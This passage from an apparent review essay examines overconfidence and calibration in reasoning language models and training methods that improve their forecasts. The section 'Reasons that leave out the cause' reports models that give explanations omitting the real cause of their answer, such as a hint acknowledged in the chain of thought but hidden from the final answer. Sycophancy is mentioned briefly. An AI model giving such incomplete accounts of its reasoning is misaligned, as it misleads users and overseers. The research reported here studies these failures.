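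The calibration error in each row should therefore be at least as large as the overconfidence, but it is far smaller in all four. The study also discarded more than half of the responses, mostly because they lacked a usable answer and confidence. The theory may still describe some chains of thought, but this experiment gives it little support.

### How often models change their minds

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can recover from a bad first step. They took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems and removed the sentences that stated the final answer. They then gave a model the solution as the first step of its chain, either intact or with the correct number replaced by one that was slightly off. With the intact step, a small DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time and Qwen3-8B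 71.4%. With the altered step, the figures were 28.5% and 37.0%.

A model that could never revise its first step would have scored close to zero with the altered version. These models recovered in roughly a third of cases, so they can revise their first step, but it still strongly influences the final answer. Revision does not always help, since Qwen3-8B ended with a wrong answer 29% of the time after a correct start.

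Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where a model's answer becomes fixed. They cut reasoning chains off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and its probability. In many chains, the model made one or more confident guesses that it later dropped, then settled on its final answer, often within a single sentence. On average, it settled nearer the middle of the chain than the end. Gemma 4 typically settled after 13–23% of the chain and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

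The text after that point often includes doubts and rechecking, but these had little effect on the answer or its probability. The theory of early commitment is therefore only partly right about these chains. Revision does practically stop at some stage, but only after real changes in the answer, and the later steps do not keep adding confidence. A reader who counts each recheck as further confirmation would make the mistake that the theory attributes to the model.

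Scalena and colleagues excluded chains in which the model could give the right answer without reasoning, or in which reasoning added little confidence. This would have removed most chains in which the model was confident from the first word. Those are among the most relevant cases, and the study cannot show how common they are.

Explanations written after a model has settled on its answer seem to be common on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models and could often read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before it appeared in the text, especially on questions that needed only recall. On hard science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the internal signal also shifted a lot, so such phrases sometimes reflect a real change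 inside the model.

Changing an answer can also correct a preference for options that merely resemble the question. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through internal steps without writing them down. The model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and accuracy in these cases was 34% higher than in the rest. When it switched, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the Linda problem, though models that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

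### When longer reasoning lowers confidence

There is equally good evidence that reasoning can reduce overconfidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the six models are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, but the results for the other four follow the same pattern.

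Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On one set of trivia questions, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5, but its calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129. The ordinary model chose one of two very high confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. Calibration also improved steadily over the reasoning models' chains of thought, but not over those of the ordinary models.

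Yoon and colleagues then ran an experiment on a reasoning model that was closely similar to the human explanation experiments. They had another model remove alternatives, doubts and changes of direction from the chains of thought, leaving only the parts that supported the final answer. The reasoning model read its edited chain and gave its answer and confidence again.

| Chain of thought | Accuracy | Calibration error, first trivia set | Calibration error, second trivia set |
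|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Only the parts that support the answer | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.359 |

(Accuracy is for the first set.) The one-sided chain left the model about as badly calibrated as no chain, although its accuracy hardly changed. Like the people who explained only a suicide or only a political career, the model became too confident when it saw the case for only one answer. The edited chains were also shorter, but length seems to have mattered less than the missing alternatives, because making the model continue its original chains for longer did not reliably improve calibration.

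Tasks with several correct answers give a similar result. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid timetable for a set of courses, or every group of numbers that added up to a target. They compared each model's confidence in its list with the share of solutions it had found. A model that is 90% confident in its list but has found only four of ten solutions is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

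With short chains, calibration error on the timetables was above 78% for all three model families. With long chains, it was below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56% for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The long and short chains mostly came from different models, so training may explain some of the difference. In a better test of reasoning itself, Guan and colleagues stopped long chains after different numbers of reflection rounds. More rounds led to more solutions and lower confidence.

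### Three ways to measure confidence

The third piece of contrary evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence on every measure used, and that one of those measures became much less reliable when a model reasoned.

That measure is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. In one example, a model had to read a length from a picture, and its chain of thought concluded that the length was 3 inches when it was actually 2. After that conclusion, the model is almost certain to write "3" as its answer. The high probability shows only that the answer fits the chain, which may itself be wrong. Across the data sets, this probability rose with reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong.

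Welch and colleagues scored each measure by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For one Qwen model on mathematical questions about images, the scores were:

| Measure of confidence | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.432 | 0.219 |
| Model's judgment of whether its answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 |
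| Agreement among ten attempts | 0.345 | 0.684 |

Reasoning made the first measure worse and the other two better on the same model and questions. On another set of questions, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the answer in the chain and recalculated the first measure. Its score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, almost the level without a chain (0.498). Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210, so the mentions of the answer had been inflating the probability.

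Agreement is still no protection against an error that all the attempts share, as the majority votes on rumours showed.

### What could reconcile the findings

Some of the conflict disappears when comparisons between different questions are separated from comparisons on the same question. In the studies by Guan and colleagues and by Welch and colleagues, longer chains went with lower confidence, but models also write longer chains for harder questions, on which they should be less confident. Confidence could still rise when a model reasons for longer about the same question, which is what Mei and colleagues studied.

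The studies also use "confidence" for different things, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another. Lacombe and colleagues measured a guess about scientists' opinions, while Guan and colleagues measured confidence that a list was complete. The probability of the answer's words partly measures how often the chain of reasoning has already mentioned the answer.

The type of task accounts for much of what remains. If a model lists the valid timetables and then finds another, the discovery proves that the first list was incomplete, so further reasoning naturally lowers confidence. In arithmetic, a check can expose a mistake. But a model that does not know when someone received an honour cannot work it out. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this point for arbitrary facts. If *A* is the true answer, *M* the trained model and *R* the response it gives after any amount of reasoning,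 then

$$I(A; R) \le I(A; M)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Reasoning can extract what the model has learned but cannot add to it. In their experiments, a model with a search tool used extra reasoning well. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of difficult research questions rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy did not change and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

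In the second situation, a model would do better to rely on a base rate, such as how often it answers similar questions correctly. If it gets 40% of obscure dates right, writing a fluent paragraph about one of them gives it little reason to report a confidence of 0.9. Kahneman and the other army assessors neglected the same kind of base rate.

The chain's content seems to matter more than its length. The best evidence comes from the experiment in which Yoon and colleagues edited the chains, because the model and the questions stayed the same. Committing to an answer early probably does harm because the chain then leaves out the alternatives. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the researchers showed them three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives, so this benefit does not depend entirely on special training.

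Training still makes a difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence in persistent errors rose less than o3-mini's, and Gemma settled on its answers earlier than gpt-oss-20b. Welch and colleagues found that a version of Qwen trained to reason was more accurate than the ordinary version but worse at judging whether its answers were correct. But these models differ in many ways, so the comparisons cannot show which part of the training is responsible.

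An experiment closer to the human ones would assign a model an answer at random, have it explain that answer, and then measure its confidence. Liao and colleagues came close by planting the first steps of the model's reasoning, but they recorded only whether the final answer was right. In most of the other studies the model chose the answer itself, so some of its extra confidence may have been justified.

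### Reasons that leave out the cause

Something other than the stated reasons sometimes determines a model's answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations gave plausible reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes two routes by which a prior belief could have such an effect. If *Q* is the question, *B* the belief, *R* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, then

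$$P(A, R \mid Q, B) = P(R \mid Q, B) \times P(A \mid Q, R, B)$$

The first factor is that the belief can shape the chain, which may then be one-sided. The second is that the belief can influence the answer directly, whatever the chain contains, in which case the chain may be irrelevant.

Confidence tends to develop differently in such chains. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) compares faithful reasoning with reasoning that relies on a shortcut, such as a hint in the prompt. With faithful reasoning, a model's confidence in its final answer tended to rise gradually. With a shortcut, it was often high near the start, and the rest of the chain justified an answer the model had already chosen. This is only a tendency, since a model that knows the answer may also be confident from the start.

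By 2026 some reasoning models usually mentioned hints in their chains of thought but rarely in their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), gpt-oss-120b acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Users who see only the answer from such a model would get a tidy argument that omits the hint, which may have influenced the answer.

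It is harder to establish how often the chains themselves are faithful. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods to judge them, which gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. It also found that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. But the size of that difference depends heavily on the method, because the two methods' results differed most, by 43 percentage points, for hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

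A model that follows a hidden hint and then writes reasons for its answer is much like Ross's participants, who explained an event that someone else had chosen. As with the attorney's convenient motive, the model would probably have written fitting reasons for whatever answer the hint pointed to, so the fit is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

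## Training and testing methods that could counteract the error

People who explain one outcome become too confident in it, so an obvious remedy is to have them consider another. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this with the two invented studies of the death penalty. Supporters and opponents had previously favoured the study they agreed with and then become more extreme in their views. This time, the psychologists asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and asked others to check at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The appeal to fairness had little effect, but considering the opposite largely removed both the biased ratings and the shift to more extreme views.

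Considering reasons for the opposite conclusion corrects a one-sided reading of the evidence but doesn't supply a base rate. A person who thinks hard about why Jack might be a lawyer can still forget that 70 of the 100 men in the group are lawyers.

Forecasting training can teach people to start from the base rate. In the geopolitical tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a course lasting less than an hour. The course taught them to find a reference class, ask how often such events had happened, and only then adjust for the details of the case. In each of the four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than untrained forecasters', comparable to a fall from 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The course also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding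 overconfidence, so the advice about reference classes may explain only part of the gain.

### Asking a model to start from the base rate

The same advice is easy to include in a prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions from ForecastBench. The table shows how some of these changes affected the Brier score, which averaged 0.21–0.23 depending on the model. Negative numbers are improvements.

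| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two effects were statistically reliable, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which did not account for how forecasts on the same question tend to resemble each other, also found reliable gains for the first two instructions.

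Telling a model to be Bayesian does not give it good likelihoods, and the model may have made up some that were too strong. Forecasts made with that prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request.

Longer prompts did no better, even when Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning changed nothing. A prompt written by superforecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to think of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, then give new odds for the event in each case. Its forecasts averaged 50%, while none of the overall averages reported for individual models exceeded 45%. Perhaps working through the imagined conditions made the events seem more likely, as imagining a Carter victory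 did for Carroll's participants.

The experiment may understate how much a base-rate prompt can help. The models were given no news, so no coverage had inflated their forecasts. Some questions were about whether an interest rate or a temperature would be higher a week later, and the base rate for those is often close to 50% anyway. A similar instruction helped Lu and Zhang's small Qwen model much more, after news had raised its forecasts far too high.

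Warnings about bias can also make models less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that they reduced accuracy by 4.4% in the family of problems that includes base rates. They then tried changing the models' internal activity directly. They located the pattern of activity that distinguished prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts discouraging it, and shifted the models away from the shortcut as they answered. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32% across all the families of bias, but steering against judgment biases lowered one model's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

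Steering a model with this method could make it neglect base rates more. The discouraging prompt for judgment biases contained the statement that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance", but a base rate is a summary of such examples.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward permits overconfidence

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earned high rewards. Developers of reasoning models usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

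Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model states a confidence of *q*. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is *p*, whatever *q* is. A model that is 30% likely to be right gets an average reward of 0.3 whether it states 30% or 100% confidence, but it gets nothing if it answers "I don't know".

Now suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score. The model loses (1 − *q*)² if it is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so its expected reward is

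$$-\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The model can affect the first term by choosing *q*, and that term is best when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Some penalties that seem sensible are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, then for an event with a probability of 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast and only 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

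In the taxi-cab problem, the probability that the cab was Blue is 0.41. A model that gives this probability has an average Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.39 of a model that ignores the base rate and gives 0.8. A right-or-wrong reward would also favor using the base rate to some extent, since "Green" is the better answer. But if 40% of the city's cabs were Blue, the correct probability would be 0.73. A model that ignored the base rate would still answer "Blue", which would now be the better answer, so a right-or-wrong reward would never correct its confidence of 0.8.

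The Brier score has a weakness of its own when the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 is never penalized, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success loses 0.24 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding the two rewards together. The expected total is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

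With honest confidence, this equals *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The honest attempt now earns 0.36 and the absurd one earns 0. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, would not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, the honest attempt would earn about −0.07, less than the absurd answer.

### Rewarding calibration

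Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer confidently.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
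| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards also had a Brier score of 0.37. Since it was wrong 37% of the time, it must have stated near-certainty for almost every answer. The combined reward lowered the Brier score to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement could have come from learning how often it was right overall, which is useful in itself. The rest came from telling better answers from worse ones.

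Changing the reward improved calibration more than written reflection did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

The model still had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar question sets. Its confidence in mutually exclusive answers to those questions often added up to more than 1, the same mistake Tetlock's experts made with their scenarios.

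Later work supports adding a reward for correctness to the Brier score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that training with both made forecasts on free-form questions more accurate than training with the Brier score alone, without worsening the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

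### Training on real outcomes

Forecasts can be checked against what actually happened. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions would have let it memorize the outcomes.

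| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining seven forecasts probably accounts for some of the gain. A version trained by the same method on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199.

A detail of the training can cancel the effect of a proper scoring rule. Many methods produce several forecasts for each question and reinforce those whose reward is above the group's average. GRPO, a common one, also divides each forecast's difference from that average by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in the group are 0.1 and half are 0. The forecasts of 0 score 0.01 higher than the others if the event does not happen and 0.19 lower if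 it does. On average, they score 0.01 lower (0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.19 = −0.01), so the scoring rule favors the forecasts of 0.1. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps the same size, so the forecasts of 0 get more reinforcement overall because they score higher nine times out of ten.

Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, including many of exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. The choice of scoring rule can also matter, even among proper ones. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with five proper scoring rules, and the resulting forecasters differed in calibration and in how much of the probability scale they used.

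Larger models also benefit from training on outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had ended in yes, and giving that base rate as the answer to every question would have scored 22.3, about half the trained model's score.

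Mantic's model must also divide its probability among scenarios, with weights that add up to one. Giving a new scenario more probability therefore leaves less for the others, which addresses the problem of assigning too much probability to each of several futures. Training improved the model by about 3 points without Mantic's research and this tool, compared with 7 points with them.

In Mantic's system, the research was finished before training began, so the model learned only how to interpret it. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model searched for evidence itself during training, so the reward could also improve its choice of evidence. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. If the score works as it does for Turtel and colleagues, both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast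 of 50%.

These studies show that training on outcomes improves forecasts, but not that models learn to weigh stories against base rates. News worsened the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's Qwen model mainly by raising their average, and the answer to most of the questions was no. A model could correct much of this error by learning to lower every forecast. It would then do well on similar questions without learning to look up how often chief executives resign, but might do badly on a set where most answers were yes. Testing the trained models on sets with different shares of yes answers would show whether they had only learned to lower their forecasts.

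### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Outcomes are a noisy training signal, because a good forecast of 0.2 looks bad whenever the event happens. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task where the best possible guess is known. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller preferred. Over five rounds, the assistant can work out how much the traveller cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

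A program they call the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating every possible set of preferences as equally likely. After each round, it uses Bayes' theorem to update their probabilities. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of each language model to imitate this program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another copy on the traveller's actual choices. After five rounds, the shares of correct recommendations were:

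| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant was right 81% of the time. Its wrong guesses were better training examples than the right answers because they reflected what the evidence supported at that point. If a traveller picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, nobody can yet know whether price or duration matters to them. A model trained on the correct answer to the next round learns to make a choice that the evidence does not justify.

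The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the Gemma models had learned. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other copy. When the Bayesian-trained copy disagreed, it tended to prefer the Assistant's second choice, a more sensible mistake than preferring the third. The model seems to have learned more than surface habits, because Tsvilodub and colleagues could also recover the Assistant's probabilities from its internal activity and partly shift its recommendations by inserting different beliefs about the traveller.

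But this task gives a model little opportunity to neglect a base rate, because the program starts by treating all preferences as equally likely. The training therefore mainly teaches the model to respond to evidence. To teach base rates, researchers could tell the model what percentage of an airline's customers care mostly about price, such as 90%, and vary that percentage from one airline to the next.

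In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with the user. They ask a model for its prior and its likelihoods, calculate the posterior that these imply, and train the model towards that posterior, so they do not need a program that knows the right answer. This training made the models' answers more consistent with each other, but it can reproduce a bad prior. In the example of the cancelled speech, a model that started with a probability of 0.3 for the criminal charges, instead of 0.01, would learn to answer about 0.87, when the correct answer was 0.14. Atwell and colleagues also propose correcting the priors against real outcomes where these are available.

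*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of poor decisions: inaccurate probabilities and choices that do not follow from the stated probabilities. Training a model to state accurate probabilities did not necessarily improve its choices, and training it to choose well did not improve its probabilities. Training on both improved both, though the size of the gains depended on whether the test questions had the same format as those used in training.

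### Applying Bayes' theorem one search at a time

A system could also ask the model only for the inputs and leave the arithmetic to a program. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this against a less formal method. In both, a model searches the web in steps. In the informal method, the model keeps a running summary of a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions, and revises the probability by its own judgment after each search.

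In the formal method, the model never revises the probability itself. After each search, it rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it were not. If the two ratings are *r*₁ and *r*₀, the program updates the odds with

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{r_1 + 0.5}{r_0 + 0.5}\right)^{\alpha}$$

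The 0.5 prevents division by zero. An exponent α below 1 reduces the weight of each search, because successive searches often return the same facts, and counting them in full each time would repeat the error of treating copied testimony as independent. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 2.43. Starting from even odds, the probability rises to 0.71 if α is 1, but only to 0.58 if α is 0.35.

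Murphy compared the formal and informal methods on 80 questions, using the same search results for both. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the starting probabilities alone scored 63.1, the best formal version scored 65.7, and the informal method scored 70.4. The formal method did worse even though Murphy chose the α for each version that scored best on those same 80 questions. For one version, the best α was 0, which means ignoring the search results.

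This is evidence against the ratings more than against Bayes' theorem. "How typical does this look?" is close to a question about resemblance, and a rating from 0 to 10 is a crude substitute for a likelihood. The starting probabilities were also weak for questions without a market price, because the program started at 0.5 instead of a base rate.

A model using the informal method can find a base rate and then abandon it. In one example, a model forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one attempt, it lowered its forecast to 0.05 after noting that efforts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 0.65 on learning of a presidential order and of Google's change to its maps, then ended at 0.28 after concluding that the site's maps were fixed images, which companies seldom redraw. It missed that point in the other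 four attempts. The average forecast was 0.57, and the name did not appear. Some increase was reasonable, since few efforts to rename places have a president's support, but raising the forecast to 0.65 almost entirely disregarded the base rate.

Supplying a base rate barely changed the informal method's accuracy on questions about data series. Murphy attributes this to the model finding better data through its own searches. The written summary improved two Gemini models' scores by 2 to 3 points but did not help GPT-5.4.

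### Checking related forecasts against each other

Testers can catch some forecasting errors without waiting for outcomes by asking a model related questions separately and comparing its answers. The probabilities it gives for an event and its negation should add up to 1. Under the conjunction rule, it also should not rate two events together as more likely than either one alone.

There is a good argument for repairing any inconsistency. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.4. The nearest consistent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. The repair lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event happens, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it does not. Because the error falls either way, the repair can be recommended without knowing the outcome.

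However, making the forecasts consistent does not necessarily improve the one that matters. Suppose a model gives the chief executive's resignation a probability of 0.10 and a resignation after an exposed fraud 0.30, when the true probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.20 for both. This correction brings the fraud forecast closer to its true probability but doubles the overall resignation forecast, which was already right. The consistency rule can show that the two forecasts conflict, but not which one to change.

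Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, try to use the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts to decide which ones to change. For each question, one language model writes related questions that cover the opposite outcome, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% must also win by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 then searches for news and answers every question separately. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revises the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy on the original question and consistency across the group, and penalized large changes.

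The table shows the changes compared with GPT-5.1's original forecasts on 243 market questions and 1,344 questions about data series. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations in nested forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Combining ten runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained reviser | +4.0% | −100% |

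The untrained reviser produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the inconsistent ones it started with. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from the trained reviser, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. The reasoning therefore contained information, missing from the consistency rules, about which forecasts to trust.

Consistent forecasts can still be far from the truth. In the first example, 0.7 and 0.3 obey the rule, and so do 0.1 and 0.9. A repair moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent pair, which may still be far from the correct one. If a model overrates every story about fraud to the same degree, its forecasts may be perfectly consistent.

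Training on outcomes does not guarantee consistent probabilities. *OpenForecaster* reports that such training reduced violations of the probability rules for "and" by 75%, measured by the profit a trader could make from them. However, violations of the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1 rose by 46%. The reduction for "and" is encouraging because the conjunction fallacy violates those rules.

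### A test that separates stories from base rates

None of these methods measures how much weight a model gives to a story's coherence relative to the base rate. Sun and colleagues come closest. They gave models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case, so that the right answer was known. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models made no errors as long as they could reason first. Strong reasoning models can evidently read a base rate from plain records, but these tables contained no stories to distract them.

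A better test would add stories without changing the correct answer. Suppose pumps on an invented island break down because of either tampering or wear. The model reads a summary of past breakdowns that gives the share due to tampering. In each new case, a sensor gives a warning that is four times as common with tampering as with wear. Each case file also contains four background facts: someone lost a promotion, someone quarrelled with the manager, someone borrowed a key, and someone visited the pump at night. These facts are all about the same engineer in the connected version and about four different people in the unconnected version.

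The records would state that files containing a connected story are equally common in cases of tampering and of wear. The story would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the correct probability would depend only on the base rate and the sensor. Without that statement, a model could reasonably treat the story as evidence.

The researchers would vary the base rate and the type of file independently, across a few hundred different invented settings. They could then fit the model's answers to

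$$\log \text{odds(answer)} = a + b \log \text{odds(base rate)} + c \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d\,S$$

where *S* is 1 for a connected story and 0 for an unconnected one. A perfect reasoner would have *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0. A value of *b* below 1 means that the model gives the base rate too little weight, and a value of *d* above 0 means that the story's coherence raises its answer without justification. A negative *a* means that the model lowers its forecasts in general, as one trained mostly on questions that end in no might do.

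The base rate has to vary because a single case cannot distinguish these errors. This table shows the answers of three imaginary models. One is correct, one gives the base rate half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), and one triples the odds whenever the story is connected (*d* = 1.1).

| Model | 10% tampering, unconnected | 10%, connected | 90%, unconnected | 90%, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
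| Half-weight base rate | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Triples the odds for a connected story | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Both faulty models give the same wrong answer, 0.57, in the second column of numbers, but the other columns distinguish them. Another term could measure whether the base rate gets less weight specifically when the story is connected, which would be the clearest sign that the story had displaced it.

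Each model would answer with and without a chain of thought. If reasoning moved *b* towards 1 and *d* towards 0, it would be correcting both errors. If it increased *d*, it would be increasing the story's influence on the model's answers. Editing the chains to remove the alternatives, as Yoon and colleagues did, would help show whether one-sided reasoning caused the increase. Some versions should also omit the base rate from the prompt and test whether the model requests it.

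A model could pass this test by ignoring stories altogether, which would be a mistake wherever coherence is real evidence. A second set of cases should therefore include records showing that half of the tampering files are connected, compared with a quarter of the wear files, so that ignoring the connection gives the wrong odds. In these cases, a connected story doubles the odds of tampering, and an unconnected one cuts them by a third. The odds should be three times as high with a connected story as with an unconnected one, so the correct value of *d* is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and the correct value of *a* is about −0.4.
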